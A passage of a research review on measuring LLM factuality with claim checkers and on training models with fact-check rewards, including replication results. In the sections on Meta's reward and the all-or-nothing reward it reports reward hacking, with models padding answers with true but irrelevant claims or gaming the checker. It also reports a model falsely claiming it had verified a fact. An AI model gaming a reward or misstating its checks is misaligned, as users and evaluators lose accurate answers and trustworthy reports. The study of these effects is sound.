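Song and colleagues also tried SAFE's extraction and filtering on five texts. SAFE removed 11% of 211 claims, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant. One removed claim gave the construction date of an Italian castle, in answer to a question about how fully furnished castles looked. VeriScore has no relevance check, so it gives credit for any supported claim, even if it is off topic.

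People preferred VeriScore's list of extracted claims to SAFE's 334 times out of 360, but this overstates VeriScore's advantage. The researchers asked them to pick the list with the least unverifiable content and, to save time and money, left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of that content.

### Precision, recall and the reward for guessing

Suppose a checker extracts T claims from an answer and finds S of them supported. Factual precision is

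P = S/T.

Precision takes no account of how much the answer covers. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also use recall at K, where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage:

R = min(1, S/K).

F1 at K combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of them:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

Here are the 20-claim answer from the earlier example and its cut-down version, scored with K = 20.

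| | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 claims supported | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 of 5 claims supported | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Scoring an answer only on precision, the share of its claims that are supported, favours shorter answers. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision. An answer with five supported claims out of five can't score higher by adding a sixth, so a model maximises expected precision by stating only the claim most likely to be supported.

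F1 at K corrects this, perhaps too strongly. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). An extra claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above S/(T + K), which is half the current F1. That threshold is 37.5% for the first answer and only 20% for the second. Until it has K supported claims, a model can therefore raise its expected score by adding claims that are more likely to fail than to pass. Schulman's proposed scoring rule has a threshold of 80%.

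The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims across all the tested models' answers, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored the same set of biographies with different values of K. The average F1 was 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29.

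Including recall in the score can change which model ranks higher. On a set of questions that mostly need short answers, GPT-4o had a higher share of supported claims (precision) than Claude 3 Haiku, at 74.7% against 72.7%. Haiku still got the higher F1 because it made 5.5 claims per answer and GPT-4o made 3.4. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops recall and reports the number of supported claims, or detail level, next to precision. That seems better for most purposes because readers can weigh precision against detail themselves.

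### FActScore against human labels

To test FActScore, Min and colleagues hired freelancers with fact-checking experience to label the claims in biographies of 183 people written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity, which can search the web. When two freelancers labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for their program. This rate is the gap between the program's average score for a system and the freelancers' average, so the program may still misjudge more than 2% of individual claims. The table shows those averages for two versions of the program. One uses ChatGPT to judge claims. The other uses a small Llama model and accepts a claim only if a statistical test also accepts it.

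| Average precision | Freelancers | ChatGPT as judge | Llama plus second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| Perplexity | 71.5% | 72.3% | 61.6% |

Each version is within two points for some systems and off by five to ten points for others. The "below 2%" figure holds only if we pick the best version for each system, and we need the human labels to know which that is. Both versions still ranked the three systems correctly, which is often enough for a benchmark.

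Averages can also hide mistakes on individual claims. If a checker wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others, its average is still exactly right. The ChatGPT version did better than the other on individual claims, although its averages were further off for two of the three systems.

Min and colleagues don't report d, the chance that the program catches an unsupported claim, but we can estimate it roughly from their other figures. For the version of the program that uses ChatGPT, d is about 0.84 on InstructGPT's biographies, 0.74 on ChatGPT's and 0.65 on Perplexity's. The program wrongly rejected roughly one supported claim in ten. The hurried crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study did far worse, with d near 0.2. If b = 1 and c = 4, and the checker has d = 0.74 and a false-alarm rate of 0.07, a claim is worth asserting only if it is at least 81% likely to be true.

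That assumes "unsupported" means "false", which isn't always true because the program and the freelancers both relied on Wikipedia. When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people, they found support for three.

### Did SAFE beat the human annotators?

The Decoder reported that SAFE gave the same verdict as human annotators on 72% of 16,011 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times and the annotators 19 times. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the annotators.

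If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong and the annotators right on about 5% of all the claims, while the reverse was true of about 21%. We don't know how often both were wrong, because the sample contained only disagreements. Because the sample had only 100 cases, the figure of 76 could easily be off by eight either way, but SAFE would still be well ahead.

The bigger problem is that the annotators and SAFE used different evidence. Min and colleagues' freelance annotators were told to check claims against English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. If a true claim was missing from Wikipedia, an annotator who followed the instructions would mark it as unsupported, and the comparison would count the annotator as wrong and SAFE as right.

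Amatya and colleagues used one program to check the same biographies twice, first against web results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. Among models that wrote full-length biographies, the two verdicts matched on only 73% to 76% of claims. So a change of evidence alone can produce about as much disagreement as there was between SAFE and the annotators. The program checked claims against only selected passages of the Wikipedia article, so a careful person would probably have found more support there.

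The comparison shows that a cheap program with web access can often correct labels made by paid fact-checkers who used one encyclopedia, but not that the program is better than people with the same search engine. As Song and colleagues point out, the comparison also covers only biographies, although SAFE's developers later used it on 38 topics.

### VeriScore and a 2026 audit

Song and colleagues asked three people to judge 320 claims from VeriScore against the search results it had retrieved. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so most of its "unsupported" verdicts are for claims that the search results neither supported nor contradicted.

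More searching did little to settle inconclusive claims. The researchers tried to settle 15 of these by hand. Two were too vague to check, and one was supported by text at the bottom of a page the search had already found. For the other 12, further searches found weak evidence against one and left 11 open.

Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore more recently. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims, seeing the evidence but not the program's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their verdict on 84% of those. Most of its errors were rejections of supported claims. Within the agreed set, 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted were supported, but so were 35% of those it rejected.

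This has a large effect on biographies, because VeriScore rejects most of the claims in them. It accepted about 35% of the claims in biographies by an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. If the audit's error rates apply there, the evidence supported about 57% of the claims, and VeriScore wrongly rejected roughly 40% of those. With b = 1 and c = 4, even certain truths stop being worth asserting at half that rate. The 40% is a rough estimate because the auditors chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the error rates leave out claims the auditors disagreed about.

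The audit may not apply to every version of VeriScore, because researchers run it with different models. Song and colleagues first used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but scoring 400 answers cost $1,038, so they trained two small open models to do it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. A stronger model may well make fewer mistakes, but scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

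### Where the errors come from

Missing evidence is probably the main cause of these mistakes. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by the ChatGPT version of FActScore and found that in 70% of them, the retrieved passages neither supported nor contradicted the claim directly. Often no single passage could have done so. Checking that an actor wasn't in a film, for example, requires reading the actor's full list of credits.

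VeriScore has a similar difficulty because its judge reads only the short extracts on the search results page. One claim was that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the extracts mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era, so VeriScore marked the claim as unsupported, though an expert might have known where to look for evidence.

Badly extracted claims cause a different kind of error by changing what the checker counts. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from one sentence about Napoleon's home in exile: that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Suppose an answer contains five supported claims and five unsupported ones. If the checker splits one of the supported claims into four, precision rises from 50% to 62% (8 of 13), even though the answer hasn't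 changed.

Leaving claims too long can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes checkers accepting a claim with several parts when the evidence covered only some of them. But some claims lose part of their meaning when split. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. A checker can confirm the title and the reputation separately without establishing that one strengthened the other. In medicine, *MedScore* (2025) lists dropped conditions among the faults an extractor may introduce. Advice that holds only for some patients then becomes a general claim, and the checker judges a claim that wasn't in the answer.

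Claim extraction isn't stable either. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half. In their audit, both annotators thought 24 of the 300 extracted items weren't claims.

Finally, the judge can misread good evidence or rely on its own assumptions. Irrelevant passages caused 17% of the judge's mistakes in Min and colleagues' sample. A Llama judge accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although a Wikipedia passage describes him as Canadian. Such errors are a particular problem when developers use a checker as a training reward, because the judge may share the chat model's assumptions and so approve the guesses that the model tends to make.

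## Do models without search hallucinate less when trained on fact-check rewards?

A program that checks claims against documents can also supply the reward in training. The trained model answers from memory, so searching can't explain a drop in its errors. This setup is the closest available test of whether a better-informed evaluator reduces hallucination. Four studies from 2023 to 2025 each tried a different version.

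### FactTune: preferring answers with fewer errors

Tian and colleagues called their method factuality tuning, or FactTune. They applied it to Llama models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks: writing short biographies of well-known people and answering questions about common medical conditions. For training, Llama-1 wrote ten biographies of each of 296 people, and FActScore scored each biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The team then compared every pair of biographies of the same person and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced 45 pairs per person, or about 13,000 in total, without any human labels.

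The team trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats the change in an answer's probability since the start of training as that answer's reward:

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Here π(y) is the model's current probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) is its probability at the start of training, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. As in an ordinary reward model, the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins is σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), and training increases this chance. At the start both rewards are zero, so the chance is 50%. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one raises the chance to 80%. A pair doesn't show which claim was wrong, so the model can only learn this from patterns across many pairs.

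A second version of FactTune uses no documents. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that fall into the most common group, so if 18 of the 20 are "cello", the score is 0.9. As Tian and colleagues describe the method, the score doesn't depend on whether the original claim matches the most common answer, so a biography that called Ma a flutist would also get 0.9 for that claim. The reward therefore favours subjects on which the model answers consistently, and only indirectly favours true claims.

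The table shows the average number of claims FActScore counted per answer when Llama-2 was asked about people and conditions that were not in the training set.

| | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat (ordinary RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama-2 after imitating the sample answers | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| FactTune with FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
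| FactTune with the model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Llama-2-Chat got 25.2% of its claims wrong in biographies and 36.4% in medical answers. The version trained with FActScore got 10.5% and 21.7% wrong, reductions of 58% and 40% as reported by Tian and colleagues.

Those figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because Llama-2-Chat was trained with human feedback on all kinds of conversation, while the FactTune models were trained only on the task they were tested on. Applied to Llama-2-Chat itself, the FActScore version of FactTune reduced the share of wrong claims by about a third in biographies (from 6.4 wrong claims to 4.1, with slightly more correct ones) and by about an eighth in medical answers. Fact-check training therefore helps an RLHF model, but the gain is much smaller than in the headline figures.

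The rater-limit explanation does not easily account for the results of the confidence version, which brought wrong claims in biographies down to about the same level as the FActScore version without anyone looking anything up. Documents made more difference to the number of correct claims, which was 17.1 for the FActScore version and 11.3 for the confidence version. They also helped more with medical errors than with errors in biographies.

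Sample biographies of the Indian industrialist Mukesh Ambani show how a model can make fewer errors without learning new facts. Before factuality training, Llama-1 gave his birthplace as Mumbai. After either kind of training, it correctly gave Aden, in Yemen. Llama-1 could probably have guessed either city beforehand, and training shifted it towards the likelier one.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both as the reward and to measure the results, so they also hired people to count errors using the relevant Wikipedia article. They did this only for Llama-1, comparing it before and after training with FActScore.

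| Share of claims correct, before → after | People's count | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 58% → 85% | 67% → 92% |
| Medical answers | 66% → 84% | 53% → 81% |

The gain in biographies is about the same whether people or FActScore check the facts. In medical answers, the gain was 18 points when people checked and 27 points by FActScore, so FActScore may have overstated the improvement. In both areas, human checks confirmed most of the gain measured by FActScore, the program that supplied the reward.

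### FLAME: errors that ordinary training adds

Lin and colleagues wanted to know which parts of ordinary training make a model less factual. They trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 on general instructions, not just biographies. The table shows how the model's biographies changed.

| | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, prompted with five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
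| After imitating human-written answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After DPO for helpfulness as well (standard training) | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Most of the added errors came from training the model to imitate human-written answers, which made its biographies fuller but doubled the number of wrong facts. Lin and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar facts in those answers, the problem Schulman had described in his talk. The DPO stage then added more detail and more errors. The model rated its own answers for helpfulness in that stage, so standard training here used human-written answers but no human ratings.

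FLAME changes both stages. The model first sorts instructions by whether they call for facts. For example, "Please give me a brief history of coffee" calls for facts, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't. For factual instructions, the model imitates answers it wrote before this training instead of human-written ones. In the DPO stage, FLAME adds pairs of answers ranked by a claim-checker with access to documents, and discards pairs whose helpfulness ratings differ by more than half a point, so that rewarding accuracy doesn't also reward unhelpfulness.

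Together, the changes raised precision by 5.6 points over standard training, and an AI judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time. But only the second change uses an evaluator with documents. Lin and colleagues also tested each change alone, on biographies and two sets of more varied questions.

| Gain in precision over standard training | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
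|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written answers only | +4.0 | +2.3 | +2.1 |
| Fact-check preferences only | +2.6 | +3.4 | +3.5 |
| Both | +5.6 | +7.1 | +6.0 |

Checking facts therefore contributed about three points on each set. Changing what the model imitated helped more in biographies, and it requires no fact-checking. Even with both changes, the finished model was less precise than the untrained one in the first table, although it gave many more correct facts.

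The training seems to have worked partly by making the model write less about obscure subjects. The standard model wrote a detailed biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew that was full of errors, while the version trained on fact-check preferences wrote a fairly short one. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of the better-known actor Ji Sung.

### Meta's three-part reward

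FactTune and FLAME both used DPO on a fixed set of answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and the checker must score them as they arrive. The checker VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which is far too slow for this. Researchers at Meta and the University of Washington cut the time to less than five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

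*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes how they used it to train Llama-3.1-8B to reason in writing before answering. The model first imitated the most precise of ten answers to each question, as judged by VeriScore. In the online stage, it wrote four answers to each of about 4,000 questions, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the four. The reward was

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W,

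where T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts and F is the number it finds supported. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, with λ and μ setting the weights of the last two.

The first term, F/(T + 1), is precision with an extra 1 in the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer contains no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that the extra 1 also favours more claims at the same precision. One supported claim out of one scores 0.50, while 30 out of 30 scores 0.97. An extra claim raises the term if its chance of being supported is above the term's current value. That threshold is about 50% for the untrained model's average answer and about 71% for the trained model's, so it rises as the model improves.

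The researchers trained versions of the model with different parts of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a version's answers to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
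| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model made half as many unsupported claims and more supported ones, so it didn't improve by saying less. The researchers describe a three-part reward, but they set λ, the weight on the detail term, to zero for this model, so that term can't explain the extra supported claims.

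Online training produced only slightly higher precision than DPO. Training the model to imitate the most precise answers raised precision to 55.9%, and DPO then raised it to 67.8%, compared with 68.1% for the main model, which was trained online. But the DPO model's win rate was only 37.8%, and the online model's answers were more detailed and more useful.

The trained model also reasons before it answers, which the untrained one doesn't. This probably isn't the main reason for the gain, because existing reasoning models did worse on the same questions than comparable models without reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-R1's precision was 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

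### Raising the score without answering better

The ablations also show reward hacking, where a model raises its reward in a way its designers did not want. The version with rewards for precision and detail had the highest precision in the table and nearly ten more supported claims per answer than the main model. Yet GPT-4o preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 36.9% of the time. The researchers found that it had padded its answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question.

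Early experiments had produced an extreme case. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A reward for precision and detail would score this answer highly, although little of it is about Wildes.

The relevance term discourages such padding. With μ = 0.1, beating the untrained model's answer adds as much reward as ten points of precision. But raising λ to 0.1 brought the padding back, and the win rate fell below 50% again. With that weight, going from 23.5 supported claims to 44.2 adds about 0.06 to the reward, as much as six points of precision.

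The main model's win rate of 54.4% suggests that it mostly avoided irrelevant claims, but a comparison of whole answers can miss a few. On Factory, a set of deliberately hard questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model reached 54.8% precision with 20.2 supported claims per answer, while DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 22.3% with 10.9. The smaller model is unlikely to know more about obscure subjects than one over 80 times its size, so it probably filled its answers with easier claims. When Amatya and colleagues trained a model on the same reward at a smaller scale, 36% of its biographies contained true but irrelevant claims.

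Two sample answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York illustrate the effect of training. The untrained model invented a founder, a deadly riot and a career at the hospital for the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, whom it described as a psychiatrist. The trained model left all of this out and gave the address, the hospital's origin as an almshouse in 1736, and bland statements such as that the hospital "offers a broad spectrum of medical specialties". (Its reasoning included a claim to have verified the address before, although it couldn't look anything up.) Most readers would prefer the second answer, but a score that counts claims gives the bland statements as much credit as the founding date.

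Later work treats these weaknesses as established. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) notes that trivially true claims inflate factuality scores, and it removes sentences that a checker could confirm from the question alone. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that claim-checkers score only what a model chose to include, so its reward adds a checklist of what a full answer should cover. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, ties the weight of its hallucination penalty to how well the answer does its medical task, because a plain penalty encourages reward hacking in long answers.

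A model can also learn to score higher with the checker without becoming more accurate. If the error rates from Amatya and colleagues' audit of VeriScore were the same before and after Meta's training, the share of claims with real support rose from about 63% to 77%, a gain of 14 points instead of 23, which is still substantial. But the error rates may have changed, because training favours claims that VeriScore can easily confirm, whether or not they are more likely to be true than the claims they replace.

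The researchers tried to limit this by using different language models inside VeriScore for training and testing, and by judging relevance with a small Llama model in training and GPT-4o in the test. But both versions of VeriScore break answers into claims and look for support on Google in the same way, so they probably share many blind spots. The researchers acknowledge that no people checked the results, because of the cost.

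### One score for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried to make reward hacking harder by giving no partial credit. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 0 if anything in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. Before training, the team saved up to ten web pages for each question. During training, software picks the eight passages most relevant to an answer, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compares the whole answer with them without first extracting claims.

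Adding true but irrelevant facts doesn't raise the score under this rule, because an answer without errors already gets the maximum and extra facts can't make up for an error. A claim passes unless the documents contradict it, so missing evidence, which caused many of the checkers' mistakes described earlier, no longer counts against true claims. But false claims also pass if the documents don't contradict them. "I don't know" scores 1, the same as a correct answer.

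With such a reward, a model never gains by adding a claim. Suppose an answer has ten claims, each 95% likely to be true, and the checker is perfect. The probability that all ten are true is about 60%. Adding an eleventh claim of the same quality lowers the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.57 but leaves expected precision unchanged. In the notation of the opening model, the benefit b is zero, so the best policy would be to assert nothing. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty too low, the model gave very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty fixed the problem.

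The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, with several different rewards. The table shows the share of wrong claims in long answers, the share of short questions answered wrongly, and the score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the overall quality of chat answers.

| Reward | Long answers | Short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
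| AI judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

VeriScore came close on long answers, but the model's answers scored worse on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues found that this model tended to make vague, high-level statements, much like the padding in Meta's experiments. With the all-or-nothing reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5.

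The short questions come from PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Both models had instructions to say "I don't know" when unsure. The figures below are per 100 questions, and some are calculated from the published error rates and accuracies.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, original model | 20 | 71 | 8 |
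| PopQA, after training | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| GPQA, original model | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| GPQA, after training | 44 | 28 | 28 |

On PopQA, training reduced the model's wrong answers by about 44 per 100 questions and its right answers by about two. (The abstract reports 44.4% fewer incorrect answers, but 44.4 is the drop in percentage points. The number of wrong answers fell by 62%.) The result was less favourable on GPQA, where wrong answers fell by about 22 per 100 questions and right answers by about five. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy hardly changed on either test. So training taught it to decline many questions it would otherwise have got wrong, without teaching it the missing facts or making it forget others.

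These are the most convincing results in the four studies because both tests have answer keys, so a model can't score well merely by producing claims that a fact-checking program accepts. The results also suggest that the original model already had some information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, and that its earlier training did too little to make it use that information.

Training mostly preserved the model's other abilities. Its average score over ten tests of chat, knowledge, reasoning and programming went from 61.6 to 62.2. But the team stopped a training run if any of these scores dropped by more than 10%, which partly guarantees this result. The team also ended the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, compared with about 2,000 for the others, so the models trained on the two fact-check rewards didn't get equal amounts of training.

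The pattern was similar for the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose wrong claims in long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7%. *Only Say What You Know* later used the all-or-nothing reward and Meta's reward as its two reinforcement learning baselines.

### What the comparison models learned from

None of the four studies compares human raters with and without search tools. Their comparison models learned from quite different kinds of feedback.

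| | Feedback behind the comparison model | Evaluator in training | Evaluator in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune | human raters | FActScore | FActScore; people for Llama-1 |
| FLAME | the model's own ratings | a similar claim-checker | FActScore |
| Meta | ordinary training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | VeriScore and a small AI judge | VeriScore with other models inside; GPT-4o |
| All-or-nothing reward | an AI judge of overall quality | Qwen3-32B with web pages | GPT-4.1 models with documents; answer keys |

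Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to comparing models that differ only in their training reward. They trained two copies of the same model on the same questions with the same algorithm, and neither copy could search when answering. The copy trained on the AI judge's ratings made slightly more false claims in long answers than the original model, while the copy trained on document checks made far fewer. The gap between the two copies was 28 percentage points, which is too large for chance or small differences in grading to explain.

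The judge and the checker also had different instructions. The judge rated overall quality from 0 to 10, while the checker was told to look only for factual errors and give no reward if it found one. In one example, correcting an answer's factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. The judge may have missed the error, which would mean a low detection rate d, or detected it and given it little weight, which would mean a low penalty c. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

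The same difficulty affects all four studies, because a fact-check reward gives the evaluator more knowledge and also puts more weight on accuracy. FactTune's preference pairs, for instance, are ranked only by factuality score. A human rater with a search engine would still weigh facts against clarity, completeness and tone.

By the rough estimates of d given earlier, the programs also catch far more false claims than hurried crowd workers with a search engine would. So even if better checking caused the whole effect in these studies, giving ordinary raters a search engine would probably reproduce only part of it.

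Chen and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the web documents with one more training run, using a judge that had the same all-or-nothing instructions but no documents. If that model had hallucinated nearly as little as the one trained with documents, the scoring rule would explain most of the reduction. They tested several other rewards, including a 0-to-10 factuality rating from the judge with documents, but did not report this one.

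## Do the reported gains hold up when others repeat the experiments?

So far, the evidence for fact-check rewards comes from the teams that designed them. Each team chose its own starting model, questions and checker, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on those choices. In an October 2026 preprint, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five experiments as their developers had described them. They then applied all five methods to a single model and ran the same tests on each resulting version.

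The five methods are FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO, which is the preprint's name for Meta's reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

### FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) trained models to write long answers, using a checker that is much like SAFE and takes its evidence from Wikipedia. It labels each answer, and each sentence in it, as good or bad, whereas DPO needs pairs of answers. A sentence is good only if the evidence supports all its claims, so the model gets some indication of where it went wrong. The training also included general preference data, and the model wrote new answers for each of three rounds.

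FactAlign raised the F1 at 100 of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, from 61.7% to 86.5%. Most of the gain came from longer answers. Claims per answer doubled from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Based on those averages, unsupported claims also rose, from about 15 to 28 per answer. But for Llama-3-8B, unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29 per answer, even though the answers grew slightly longer.

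Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained reasoning models on short questions with known answers. Their reward has three parts:

- +1 for the right format and −1 for the wrong one;
- +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer;
- the share of claims in the model's reasoning that a program finds supported, from 0 to 1.

They tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 300 SimpleQA questions with different parts of the reward switched on. The figures are percentages of questions.

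| Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.7 | 78.0 | 20.3 |
| Format only | 2.0 | 74.0 | 24.0 |
| Format and fact-checked reasoning | 2.0 | 80.7 | 17.3 |
| Format and final answer | 2.0 | 60.7 | 37.3 |
| All three parts | 1.7 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| All three, but −1 for declining | 1.0 | 78.7 | 20.3 |

Training turned wrong answers into refusals but didn't change the share of right answers. Checking the facts in the reasoning didn't reduce wrong answers on its own, and it helped little when combined with the reward for the final answer. On a Chinese version of the test, the model trained without the fact-check gave fewer wrong answers than the one trained with it (41% versus 58%).

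The last row of the table is the most useful for assessing the rater-limit explanation. The evaluator still has the answer key, so it can catch almost every wrong answer. But the scoring now penalizes declining as much as being wrong, and the whole benefit disappears. This is the c = 0 case in the opening model, where guessing has a higher expected reward than declining, however good the checker is.

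Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, also used short questions with answer keys. They asked the model each question six times and recorded how often it was right and whether its answers agreed with each other. They described the result in words, as a "knowledge state", and added it to the prompt. The reward gives a point for a correct answer, plus a bonus or penalty that depends on the knowledge state. In the published formula, this bonus or penalty is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can't favor declining over guessing.

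Once FAITH's model is trained, a separate model retrieves Wikipedia passages and corrects its answers, so the finished system can search. This step accounts for most of the published gain. On questions the model seemed to know, the full system improved on plain imitation by about 10 points on average. Without retrieval, the improvement was only 1.2 points.

### Repeating each experiment

The table compares the published results with those of Amatya and colleagues. Arrows show the change from the comparison model to the trained one.

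| | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography precision | 42.3% → 47.9% | 51.6% → 54.2% |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, Gemma-2B retrained, F1 at 100 | 61.7% → 86.5% | 42.8% → 40.1% |
| KnowRL, released model, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
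| FactGRPO, Alpaca Fact precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH without retrieval, average gain | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

Amatya and colleagues conclude that none of the five results reproduces in full. That conclusion is fair, but the reasons differ a lot between methods.

In the repeated experiment, FLAME scored 54.2% on biographies, up from the published 47.9%. But the standard model also scored higher, so FLAME's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness did not hold up, since an AI judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time. This failure is hard to interpret because the repeat used a newer judge and substitutes for the code and reward models, which Lin and colleagues had not released.

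Repeating FactAlign's training on Gemma-2B made the model slightly worse, but the repeat left out the general preference data. Huang and Chen had also found no gain from the factuality data alone in their original tests (61.7% to 61.3%).

Their released Llama-3-8B model did better. On 190 prompts, it averaged 32.4 supported claims per answer, up from 30.5 for its starting model, and 12.0 unsupported claims, down from 14.7. F1 at 100 rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2). This is the most encouraging result in the preprint because the model made fewer unsupported claims without losing supported ones.

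After training, the released KnowRL model was nearly three times as accurate on the questions it attempted, but it declined 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10.2%. Its right answers fell from nine to two and its wrong answers from about 440 to 33, which many users would think a good trade. With Schulman's penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, though, declining all 500 questions would have scored even better.

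In four of the team's own five KnowRL runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions. The reward makes this likely. If we ignore its other parts, an attempt scores 3p − 1 on average, where p is the model's chance of being right, and declining scores 1. Declining therefore scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds, so a model that rarely knows the answer should decline almost everything. In the one run that followed all the published settings, the model ended up declining 0.2% of questions.

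**FactGRPO.** Amatya and colleagues ran their repeat for 400 training steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original. They trained only a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a frozen model, whereas Meta's researchers trained the whole model. Before measuring anything, Amatya's team predicted a gain far below the published one. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. We can infer little from this about what the full training would do.

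Both teams began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored its biographies with VeriScore, but one got a starting score of 25.9% and the other got 35.8%. This difference of about ten points comes from how each team ran the test, and it is larger than most of the gains in the table.

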